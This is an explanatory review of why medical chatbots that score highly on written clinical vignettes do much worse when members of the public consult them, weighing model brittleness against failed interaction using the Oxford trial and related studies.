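# Why medical chatbots do worse with real users than on written cases: model brittleness or failed interaction

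## The gap and its two explanations

A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers in text, and a chatbot is a language model with a conversational interface. ChatGPT alone receives more than 40 million health questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. These models score highly on written medical cases, but the people who consult them often end up with the wrong answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a 2024 randomised trial in which an Oxford team tested the models alone and with users on the same cases. When the researchers gave one of three models the full text of a case, the model named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Members of the public who discussed the case with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

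A condition counted as relevant if it appeared in the differential diagnosis, a list by four doctors of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The trial also scored the disposition, meaning the recommended level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The models alone chose the correct disposition 56.3% of the time, and people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time. The vignette-to-practice gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on written cases and the accuracy people reach when they use it. The Oxford trial only partly reproduced practice, because its participants were acting out a written case and had no symptoms of their own.

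### What the author of a vignette has already done

A vignette is a short description of a patient, written by clinicians who have already selected the relevant facts. It usually gives the patient's age, sex, medical history and symptoms. *Online Symptom Checkers*, a set of recommendations for testing symptom-checking apps, points out that a clinician assessing a vignette cannot ask further questions, examine the patient or pick up nonverbal cues.

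One of the Oxford cases describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache on a night out at the cinema. The student has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed in the space around the brain, and the clue is the word "suddenly". In a clinic, the doctor would have to know that the speed of onset matters and ask about it, but here the vignette's author has already put the answer in a word that a reader will not miss. The Oxford doctors also revised each case until they agreed that the best disposition was unambiguous to a trained professional, which removes another difficulty of ordinary medicine. However, they added irrelevant details to every case, so the reader still has to do some of the work of picking out what matters.

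Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, add that clinicians mostly write such cases afterwards, when they know the diagnosis, laboratory results and examination findings. A patient at home knows none of these. Kopka and Feufel use the term "technical accuracy" for what vignette tests measure, and they object to the unstated assumption that users who receive correct advice will act on it correctly.

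The gap between tidy tests and messier ones extends beyond one trial. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 39 benchmarks, or standard test sets, for medical language models. Twenty-one test knowledge, largely through licensing exam questions. Fifteen try to get closer to practice, for instance by having the model diagnose difficult published cases, work through electronic health records or reply to a patient over several turns. The other three do both. Leading models scored 84–90% on the knowledge tests and 45–69% on the practice tests. By task, accuracy was 85–93% for recalling facts, 50–60% for clinical reasoning and 40–50% for judging safety.

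Gong and colleagues calculate the review's headline gap of 39 to 45 percentage points by comparing the knowledge scores with the lowest practice score. Against the highest, the gap is 15 to 21 points. The lowest score also comes from DiagnosisArena, a collection of hard cases from leading medical journals on which practising physicians averaged 20%, so a model scoring 46% did more than twice as well as the doctors. Other practice scores don't measure accuracy. The 60% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, is a grade against rubrics written by doctors. Because the benchmarks test models in isolation, users' behaviour cannot explain the lower scores, but harder tasks and weak models can.

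### Model brittleness and interaction failure

The first explanation, model brittleness, is that the model's own judgement fails when wording, format, completeness or typicality departs from clean test cases. On this view, a high score on a vignette may come from recognising a familiar pattern. If so, a perturbation test, which changes the wording or format of a case while keeping its clinical content, should lower the score. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 68 exam questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". All six models tested lost accuracy, the worst falling from 81% to 43%, and the team concluded that such systems are "more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest". *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* gives a similar explanation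 in its title.

In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), GPT-4o slightly outscored physicians on a set of triage cases, 91.7% to 90.5%, but its score fell by about 10 points when the researchers made the patient's tone more colourful. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), five of seven models got 39 of 40 clean cases right, and a small model was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5 on the clean tests. On this view, clean cases are too easy to distinguish a sound model from a fragile one. The paper also equates its noisy test condition with clinical reality, but that is an assumption, because researchers wrote the noise.

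If the brittleness account is right, we should expect chatbots to do poorly with the public, and coaching users would not solve the problem. Real messages are informal, incomplete and often anxious, so they differ from clean written cases in several ways at once.

The rival explanation is interaction failure, in which the model could give the right answer but the user doesn't get it from the conversation. The best argument for this is the Oxford comparison, where accuracy fell sharply when a person came between the same models and the same cases. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that "AI has the medical knowledge" and that the problem was interaction with people. With the models already near 95%, he thought there was little to gain from adding medical knowledge. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a breakdown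 in both directions. Participants often did not know which facts the model needed, and the replies mixed good and bad advice in a way that made the good hard to pick out.

Brittleness could explain the gap too, because adding a person replaced the doctors' prose with that person's own, and a brittle model would do worse with the new wording. The Oxford team's statements also differ on the cause. The same press release lists among its findings that the models gave very different answers to slightly different questions. In it, Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, warns of wrong diagnoses and of chatbots that fail to recognise when a patient needs urgent help. That last failure leads to under-triage, in which the chatbot recommends less urgent care than the case needs.

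Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of nerves. People who suspect brittleness think a chatbot's score on written cases overstates its competence, as the cheat's pass does, while those who blame the interaction think its results with users understate it, as the nervous student's fail does. We can't tell which explanation is right from a single score, because passing one test does not establish a capacity and failing one does not rule it out, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says in restating the distinction.

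Millière and Rathkopf warn against reading every failure as missing competence. Some failures come from what they call auxiliary factors, which hurt performance but are not part of the ability being tested. For example, a model may do badly when it has to answer "1" or "2" to say which of two sentences is better English, yet assign the higher probability to the grammatical sentence when researchers check the probabilities directly. The answer format is unrelated to grammar, but understanding a patient's rambling description may be part of medical competence, since few people would consider a doctor competent who could diagnose only from tidy summaries. Medical educators have met the same problem with trainees, and *Teaching Medical Procedural Skills for Performance* cautions that competence in a simulated setting does not guarantee that the skill will carry over to the clinical workplace.

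### From symptom to decision

It helps to break a consultation into the steps that have to succeed. First, enough facts must reach the model (S, for sufficient facts). Then the model must state the right answer given those facts (M). Then the user must adopt it (U). In the headache case, the sudden onset has to get into the chat, the model has to call it an emergency, and the student has to go to hospital. The last step is uptake: whether the user adopts a correct suggestion and rejects an incorrect one. In symbols,

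P(final answer right) = P(S) × P(M|S) × P(U|M) + R

where P(M|S) is the probability that the model is right in those conversations where it had enough facts, and P(U|M) is the probability that the user follows it when it had the facts and was right. R collects every other route to a right answer. A user may know the answer already and ignore a mistaken chatbot, or the model may guess correctly from too little information.

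A vignette test fixes S at 1 because the case includes all the facts, and it has no U because nobody has to be persuaded. It therefore measures only P(M|S) for cases in a clinician's wording. The Oxford figure of 94.9% is an estimate of this probability. The two explanations differ on whether P(M|S) stays near 95% when the same facts are in a patient's words. On disposition, the models were wrong almost half the time even on clean text, so neither brittleness nor a user is needed to explain that inaccuracy.

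The final score cannot tell the explanations apart. Here are two sets of invented numbers:

| | Weak model | Weak exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Enough facts reach the model | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Model is right, given enough facts | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| User adopts the right answer | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Product of the three | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Other routes (R) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Final answer right** | **0.338** | **0.338** |

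Both columns end at about 34%, close to the Oxford result. The gap also need not have a single cause. Three links that each hold 70% of the time give the same figure (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 34%) if there are no other routes to success. Because these rates multiply, the gain from repairing one link depends on how good the others are, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of the gap to any one link.

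### Four comparisons

To separate the columns, researchers have to hold part of the consultation fixed and change the rest, and there are four natural ways to do this. The table shows what result each would give with the invented numbers, keeping R at 5 points for simplicity.

| What stays the same | What changes | If the model is weak | If the exchange is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| The users | A new model that is always right when it has enough facts | Final accuracy rises from 34% to 77% | It rises from 34% to 35% |
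| The model | Someone supplies the missing facts | Final accuracy rises to 37% | It rises to 63% |
| The transcript | Clinicians read what the user wrote | Clinicians find the answer in 90% of chats, the model in 36% | Clinicians find it in 50%, the model in 48% |
| The advice | A new decider adopts every correct suggestion | Final accuracy rises to 41% | It rises to 53% |

Swapping the model is the easiest comparison to run, but its results are also the easiest to misread. Responding to the Oxford results, an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times, in a report reprinted as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), that the company had retired the model used in the trial and that its successors are significantly better on health questions. The spokesperson also said that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up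 question. A newer model may therefore both draw out more facts and judge them better, so better results with users would not show which change was responsible. They would support the brittleness explanation only if the improvement remained when both models received the same facts in the same messages.

A fair test of the two explanations adds the facts a patient left out, worded as the patient would have typed them. If researchers instead add a fact such as sudden onset in a neat clinical sentence, the input becomes cleaner as well as more complete, and a brittle model may improve because of the cleaner wording. With the patient's wording, the model should answer correctly if the problem was failed interaction, but should often still fail if the problem was brittleness.

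Giving the transcript to clinicians tests whether the user's messages contained enough information to reach the right answer. If doctors can reach it from those messages and the model could not, the model's judgement is at fault; if the doctors can't either, the messages lacked the necessary facts. The table assumes that doctors never err, but they scored 90.5% in *Sense and Sensitivity*, so the benchmark should be what clinicians actually score on the same text. They should also read it without the model's replies, which might lead them towards its mistakes.

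Having someone other than the original user choose from the suggestions in the same chat isolates uptake. Another reader may pick up a correct suggestion that the user passed over, so interaction failure predicts a sizeable gain. Brittleness predicts a smaller one, because the correct suggestion is more often absent. Doctors would be poor substitutes because they can use their own knowledge to reject bad advice, which raises R and makes the advice look better than it was. Other members of the public would be a better choice, as would a fixed rule such as always taking the model's first suggestion.

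### Whose job is it to ask?

S depends on both the user and the model, although the chain has so far treated it as the user's alone. Getting the clinically relevant facts from the patient is called elicitation. The patient may volunteer them, or the model may ask for them. Doctors regard asking as a large part of their craft. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history alone matched the one they finally accepted.

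Hua and colleagues also tested chatbots. In one case, the patient first reports vomiting and suspects food poisoning, but does not mention having diabetes and skipping an insulin dose. Those facts raise the possibility of ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. A language model played the patient and answered only what the chatbot asked. The diabetes came up before the script disclosed the missed insulin in only one of six runs across three models. After that disclosure, every model identified the risk and urged more urgent care. Six runs of one case are too few to show how common this is, but they illustrate how a model can have the relevant knowledge and still not ask the question that would let it use that knowledge.

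This is an interaction failure by the definitions above, since the model could give the right answer once it had the fact. An examiner would mark the same behavior in a medical student as a clinical failing. Both descriptions are accurate. Whether asking questions should count as competence matters mainly for what developers may claim about their models.

Larger samples contain both kinds of fault. For *MedRoundsQA* (2026), reviewers examined 943 consultations in which a model had reached a wrong diagnosis or none. In 30%, the model never asked the few questions that the reviewers considered decisive, a failure at S that the user did not cause. In another 40%, it drew out enough evidence but then hedged or spoke generically about further tests, a failure at M.

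Whether a user takes up a correct suggestion also depends partly on the user and partly on how plainly the model put it. The same model with the same patients can score quite differently depending on who leads the conversation. In a user-guided conversation, the user decides what to mention and the model answers, so P(S) mostly reflects what people think to say. In a model-led interview, the model asks a series of questions before it gives an assessment, so P(S) mostly reflects how good those questions are.

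## Trials in which members of the public ask a chatbot about a written case

The fullest evidence on user-guided conversation comes from the Oxford trial, which Bean and colleagues describe as the largest user study of language models for medical self-diagnosis. The researchers scored the users' final answers and also searched the chats for mentions of relevant conditions, so one can tell roughly at which step the right answers were lost.

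### How the Oxford trial worked

Between August and October 2024, the team recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The team randomly assigned them to four groups, each demographically similar to the national population. Three groups used chatbots running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ (which searches the internet before it replies) respectively. Participants did not know which model they had. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two cases, and the team collected data until every group had given 600 responses.

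The ten cases ranged from a common cold, hay fever and tinnitus to gallstones, pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). For each case, participants first chose the service they needed from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance. Only the option the doctors had agreed on counted as correct. Participants then had to name all the medical conditions relevant to that choice. One match with the doctors' list was enough, and wrong guesses were not penalised. The scoring program accepted misspellings and made four mistakes in a sample of 200 answers that the team also scored by hand.

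The researchers put the same two questions to the models alone and collected 600 responses per model. They had registered their plan for the human trial in advance but added these solo runs later to help explain their findings.

Chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* gives the control group's score as 47%, and Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Together, these figures imply a score of about 33.5% for chatbot users as a whole (47% is equivalent to odds of 0.89, and 0.89 divided by 1.76 is about 0.50). The control group was also better at naming "red flag" conditions, the serious ones a doctor would want to rule out.

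The groups did not differ significantly on disposition. About 43% of answers were right, compared with 20% expected from random guessing, and participants in every group tended to under-triage.

### Where the right answers went

Bean and colleagues counted how often the model named a relevant condition at any point in a conversation. This rate combines the first two links of the chain, S (enough facts reach the model) and M (the model is right), which they did not measure separately. It also includes conversations in which the model named a relevant condition without having enough facts.

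| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer contains one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Most that uptake can have been | 53% | 51% | 47% |

The third row gives upper limits because the paper shows each group's final score only on a graph, without the exact number. The last row divides those limits by the second row, which assumes that every correct final answer came from the chat. Some users probably knew the answer already, so true uptake was lower. This means that when the model had named a relevant condition, users left it out of their answers at least about half the time.

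Averaged over the three models, the share of right answers was 95% for the model alone, 69% in conversation, and about 34% in the users' answers. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a set of studies from Google, attributes the gap to users' difficulty in supplying the necessary context. Missing context can explain the fall from 95% to 69%, but the larger fall from 69% to 34% came after the model had already named a relevant condition.

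Users would have scored at most 46% if the models had named a relevant condition as often in conversation as they did alone and users had adopted it at the same rate as before. That is roughly what the control group scored without a chatbot. If users had instead adopted every relevant condition that came up, they would have scored 69%.

Command R+ was the weakest model on the written cases but did best in conversation. The margins of error are about six points either way, so the reversal may be due to chance. Even so, Llama 3 scored eight points higher than Command R+ on the written cases and had no visible advantage once people were typing the messages. Command R+'s better performance in conversation didn't help its users, who listed slightly fewer relevant conditions than the other chatbot users did.

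The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given 34%, so users were only slightly better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Users also dropped some correct answers simply because they listed fewer conditions than the models suggested. Someone who keeps 1.33 of 2.21 suggestions at random will keep any particular one about 60% of the time, which accounts for much of what looks like poor uptake.

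It would be unfair to blame only the users for this, since they asked for help because they could not judge the conditions themselves. Doctors also have trouble using a model's advice. In an earlier study that Bean and colleagues cite, physicians with a language model did only marginally better than physicians without one, and worse than the model alone.

The evidence for interaction failure is weaker for disposition, the choice of what level of care to seek, than for naming conditions, yet patient safety depends more on disposition. GPT-4o alone chose the right level of care 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. People using GPT-4o and Command R+ did significantly worse than the model alone, but the difference for Llama 3 was small enough to be chance. Users chose the wrong level of care about 57% of the time and the models alone did so 44% of the time, so a perfect conversation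 would have prevented only a small part of the users' errors.

### What the conversations contain

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case, to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. One user with the gallstones case, for example, did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In seven of the 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. In the other nine, the model received only the partial account.

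A sample of 30 conversations is too small to show that missing facts explain the whole fall from 95% to 69%, even though the share of conversations with missing facts (9 of 30, or 30%) is close to the share of all conversations in which the models failed to name a relevant condition (31%). If 21 of 30 conversations contained enough facts, the true share could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%. At 83%, the models would have named a relevant condition in at most 82% of the conversations with enough facts, compared with 95% on the doctors' text, and brittleness could account for the difference. A model can also name a relevant condition from a partial account, and the more often that happened, the worse the models must have done when they had enough facts.

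The transcripts also contain mistakes that users did not cause. In two conversations the model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others it focused on a term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One reply recommended that a user in Britain call a partial American phone number and the Australian emergency line. These are failures at M, though the team did not say how many of the 30 final answers these failures made wrong.

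Some users made mistakes of their own. Several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest anything else. Two seem to have trusted the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". Others coped well. A user with the kidney-stone case noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

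The two best-known conversations in the trial are about the brain haemorrhage described earlier. Both users told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present the pair as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages, which would make it evidence of brittleness. However, only the user who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which was the one fact the case's writers had included as a clue.

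In *Medical chatbots*, the biostatistician Lumley (2026) accepts that it may seem unfair to blame a chatbot for what nobody told it, but replies that learning which questions to ask is an important part of doctors' training. By that standard, GPT-4o failed to draw out the information it needed. It arguably also misjudged the information it had, since both users mentioned a stiff neck, which Lumley counts as a second sign of something very serious, and the doctors' list for this case included meningitis. A careful reader of the less complete message would have had reason to worry even without the word "suddenly", so the pair of messages is evidence for both explanations. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, likewise attributes the results of the trial as a whole to both human and model factors.

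The Oxford team has released the 1,800 chatbot conversations as a dataset called HELP-Med, so researchers can now make the comparison with clinicians who read only the users' messages. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two expert raters scored 12 of these conversations on a scale originally designed for doctors' dealings with patients. The raters did not know which model had replied or whether the user had chosen correctly. Their scores can describe how well a model conducts a conversation, but not whether the user had supplied enough facts.

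### Why people leave facts out

The Oxford transcripts show what people left out but not why. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to think aloud while they consulted a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Metacognition means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, such as judging whether a description is good enough to send. Each participant acted out two of six cases, such as migraine or insomnia, with the case on screen beside the chat.

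Eight of the 15 said the empty text box left them unsure how to phrase a message or what to disclose. One of them, who used chatbots most of the time, could not decide whether to start with a few symptoms or an entire medical history.

Some participants deliberately held facts back. Five tested the chatbot first with questions such as "what are migraines?" and disclosed more only if the reply matched what they already knew. Four thought it safer to give no personal details, and asked about the common causes of stomach pain instead of describing the pain. They did so even though the patient was fictional, and people with a real and embarrassing symptom would have more reason to withhold it. One Oxford participant also appears to have withheld a fact to check the model's suggestions against it later.

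Eleven of the 15 participants had difficulty putting bodily sensations into words, which was the most common problem. A patient in a clinic can say that their throat feels uncomfortable and let the doctor find out what that means, but participants believed they could rely only on their own words with a chatbot. Six typed every symptom they could think of into one long message, while six started with whatever seemed most serious and then worried about what they had missed.

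Four of the five participants over 65 had a better method. They used the questions doctors usually asked them (when a symptom began, how often it came, how severe it was) as a checklist. In the headache case, the question about when the symptom began would have brought out the sudden onset. Six participants eventually told the chatbot to ask the questions itself. When it asked an overwhelming number at once, they adapted again, for example by requesting one question at a time.

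The same sessions help to explain poor uptake of the chatbot's suggestions. Eight people were unsure which points mattered most in a long reply that did not highlight them. Five coped by reading the bold headings and four by skipping to the summary at the end, so they could easily miss a correct suggestion in the middle of a paragraph. Four participants, all of them older, thought the chatbot had misunderstood them when it replaced their own words with medical terms they did not know.

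Ramesh and colleagues did not score anyone's conclusions, and a sample of 15 cannot establish how common any of these habits is. But the sessions give reasons not to blame the problem simply on careless users. Most of the participants were trying hard to be complete, and the interface gave them no help in working out what a complete account would contain.

### Advice without a conversation

A German trial from March 2024 gave participants advice without a conversation. Six hundred people each read one of 27 cases, which real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms themselves, so participants could not leave any out.

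Among Ada users, the share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% before the advice to 64.5% after it. The app had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) when tested alone, so its users closed about two-thirds of the gap between their own accuracy and the app's. Among ChatGPT users, accuracy barely changed, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

Although the average score stayed flat, people recognised more of the emergencies after reading ChatGPT's advice (90.9%, up from 68.2%) and fewer of the cases in which the patient could safely stay at home (8.1%, down from 16.3%). There were too few emergencies for the rise to be statistically significant. Most people (83%) kept their first choice. Of the 50 who changed it, 39 moved to a more urgent level of care.

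ChatGPT received each case in full and in a patient's own words, so poor elicitation cannot explain why it failed to help here. Its advice seems to have leaned towards caution, and people partly followed it. That is a weakness in the model's judgement, but not necessarily brittleness, since the trial did not compare these patient-written cases with tidier versions of the same facts. Set against the Oxford finding, the results with Ada suggest that members of the public can use advice when it is good and clear enough, and that low uptake is therefore not a fixed property of lay people. However, the test was easier than ordinary use of the app, because nobody had to go through its questions.

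The same researchers interviewed 24 other people who used one of the two systems directly. Participants liked Ada's estimates of how many people out of 100 with such symptoms have a given condition, and wanted similar numbers from ChatGPT. A few who felt overwhelmed by a list of possibilities decided to see a doctor as soon as they could. Some people therefore seek more care than they need when given an unranked list, whereas users in the Oxford study tended to seek too little, although the models there also offered several possibilities. Whether people seek too much or too little care seems to depend on the cases and the advice as well as on the people.

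### Exam questions and simulated users as substitutes

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts the results of these trials. Bean and colleagues tried two. The first was MedQA, a standard benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. They picked 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten cases and compared each model's score on them with the results of the people who had used that model on the matching case.

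The models mostly reached 60% on the MedQA exam questions, which is roughly the pass mark. For every model and case, the exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition, and in several instances a model scored above 80% when fewer than 20% of its users named one. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so they did not predict which cases would give users trouble. Some of this could be noise, because MedQA had only six questions on tinnitus and ten on the brain haemorrhage, and a score based on six questions is very rough.

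The second substitute was a simulated patient, played by the language model GPT-4o. It received the case, the two questions from the trial, and an instruction to behave as a patient without medical knowledge. It consulted each of the three chatbots ten times per case, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right disposition in 57.3%. They did far better than the human participants on conditions and clearly better on disposition.

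The simulated users' scores also did not predict which cases people would find hard. If simulated and human scores rose and fell together point for point, a line through the results would have a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for disposition, and all close to zero or slightly negative for conditions. The simulated users also varied much less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, they chose the right disposition either all ten times or not at all.

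Accuracy fell from 94.9% when the models worked alone to 60.7% when simulated patients consulted them, so human failings cannot be the whole explanation for poor results with real users. A simulated patient has the whole case in its prompt and no privacy to protect, which rules out forgetfulness and shyness as causes of this drop. One possible cause is brittleness. The team had told the simulated patient to use everyday language and keep its messages short, so the chatbot received the case in pieces and in lay terms. Sayres and colleagues mention earlier work in which models did much worse when information arrived over several turns than when they had it at the start. The simulated patient may also have left things out, or dropped correct suggestions from its final answer. Without a count of which facts reached the chatbot, the drop does not favour either explanation.

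### Three objections to the trial

The most serious objection is that the scoring favored longer lists, because a single match was enough. The models working alone were asked for all the relevant conditions, whereas a user who types "what should I do?" is not asking for a list. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average in conversation, but the paper does not report how many they listed alone. If each condition had an independent 34% chance of being relevant, the rate in the chats, a list of two would contain a relevant condition 56% of the time and a list of seven about 95% of the time. Real suggestions are not independent, and the models may well have been more precise on the full text. Still, some unknown part of the fall from 95% to 69% could come from shorter lists rather than from model brittleness or failed interaction.

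Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, made a related complaint to heise, that it was "somewhat misleading" to say the models did better alone, since people with expertise had probably written the queries. The queries in fact consisted of the case text and the participants' own questions, so the expertise lay in how the doctors had written the cases. The complaint is fair when applied to the cases, and it then amounts to the brittleness explanation.

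Neither point affects the comparison between chatbot users and the control group, because both groups answered the same question and were scored the same way. This comparison is also the part of the trial that the team planned in advance and randomised. It supports the conclusion that these chatbots did not help, but it cannot show why.

A second objection is that the participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to role-play, which could bias the results in either direction. They had read a text that contained every relevant fact, whereas a real patient has to notice the symptoms first. But they could not check their own bodies when the chatbot asked about something the text did not cover, and they had less reason to persist than someone in pain. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce urgency or stress, and that results might differ for rare conditions or unusual symptoms.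 Only research on people with real symptoms, such as the SymptomAI study, can show the direction of the bias.

The third objection is that the models all date from 2024. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound on performance. They write that newer models are likely to score higher on medical benchmarks, but that it is unclear whether those gains will reach users or merely widen the gap. The 2024 models had little room to improve at naming conditions from a full case, and the most room at choosing the right level of care. A newer model could therefore help users more by choosing that level correctly, asking for missing facts and offering fewer wrong suggestions.

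Since the paper appeared, Bean, Payne and colleagues have corrected only the axis labels on one chart, in *Publisher Correction*. The change does not affect the results.

### What newer models add

Tests without users give some idea of how the advice itself has changed. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* reports on a comparison of models that included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The models were good at recognising when a patient needed treatment, but 70% of their errors came from cases in which self-treatment would have been enough. Only a few models, including GPT-5, ever recommended self-treatment. If users followed such advice, the typical mistake would be an unnecessary appointment, and the under-triage that Bean and colleagues found in every group would become rarer. This test can't show whether users would follow the advice.

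Sayres and colleagues let members of the public ask a 2025 model about their own health. Starting from Google's off-the-shelf Gemini 2.5 Flash, they developed the Wayfinding AI, which they trained and instructed to ask for context before settling on an answer. In three rounds of interviews with 33 people, participants valued these questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns.

The team then compared the two versions with 130 people, who spent at least three minutes with both, in random order and without knowing which was which. They rated the Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their situation. Its design addresses the problem Ramesh and colleagues describe, because users no longer have to decide what a complete account would contain. The Wayfinding AI also changed the screen layout, putting the best answer so far in one column and the questions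 in another, so the ratings reflect the layout as well as the questions.

However, the Google team measured what participants thought of the conversation, not whether they ended up with a correct diagnosis or disposition. Checking that would have been difficult, because nobody had established what was wrong with them. Satisfaction is a poor substitute, since users in the Oxford trial could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. In that trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better at choosing a disposition and worse at identifying conditions. The Google result therefore supports the narrower claim that a model can ask more of the questions and people will tolerate it.

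A much larger trial in China should provide more evidence about accuracy. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology enrolled 6,360 adults between April and July 2025, according to its registration, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The registration, last updated in November 2025, lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

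Its design avoids several weaknesses of the Oxford trial. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, each participant reads one of 48 short cases, names up to three possible causes in order of likelihood, and chooses how soon the patient needs care. The participant then uses either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, V3 or R1, and answers again. Comparing the two sets of answers shows who abandoned a right answer and who gained one, as in the German trial, but here after a real conversation. The limit of three causes stops people from scoring well by giving long lists. The researchers also gave the cases to four models working alone and to 33 experienced general physicians, whose answers provide a human benchmark that the Oxford trial lacked.

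The researchers, who have not yet published results, will exclude anyone in the search group who finishes in under three minutes, but anyone in the DeepSeek group who finishes in under six. A difference may be reasonable because chatting takes longer than searching. But if the higher threshold removes more of the careless answers from the DeepSeek group than the lower one removes from the search group, the chatbot will look better than it is. The researchers will also exclude people who answer "don't know", a response that a confusing chatbot might well cause.

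## Tests that change how a case is worded or answered, with no user present

In the Oxford trial, the models named relevant conditions less often in conversation than when given the doctors' text. Users' messages both left out facts and used informal wording, so it is hard to tell which caused the drop. Researchers can separate the two with perturbation tests, which involve no user. Uptake (U) therefore cannot affect the scores, and if both versions of a case contain the same facts, S does not change either. Any difference in scores must come from M, the model's judgement when it has enough facts, so these tests provide the most direct evidence on brittleness.

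The inference may be wrong if a rewrite drops or alters a clinical fact, making a different answer correct. It may also be wrong if a new answer format changes how researchers score the advice but not the advice itself.

### Changing the options, the typing and the tone

Bedi and colleagues changed only the answer options in 100 exam questions, replacing the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this new option was correct in 68 of them. Accuracy fell least for the two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1 lost 9 percentage points and o3-mini lost 16, while the other four models lost between 26 and 38.

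Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score the same on both versions, because the medicine is the same. But the altered version is harder, because a model has to be confident that every option offered is wrong instead of picking the one that fits best. No doctors took the altered exam, and their scores might have fallen somewhat too. The result is good evidence that exam scores overstate what most of these models could do in early 2025. It is weaker evidence about how they handle patients, who do not supply a list of options.

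In 2025, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested models on messages closer to those real patients write. According to Medical Economics, the team made nine kinds of change to patients' messages across more than 6,700 scenarios, including typos, informal grammar and swapped gender markers. MIT News reports that details such as extra white space or colourful language can make a model's treatment recommendations less accurate. White space has no clinical meaning, so any effect it has is brittleness. The effect of tone is harder to classify, because a patient who describes pain dramatically may be in more pain, and a doctor might reasonably respond to that.

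The follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, measured how doctors react to the same rewrites, which swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the tone more colourful or more uncertain. Ten doctors and five models judged whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed to be seen in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. Three doctors read each version, and no doctor saw more than one version of a case.

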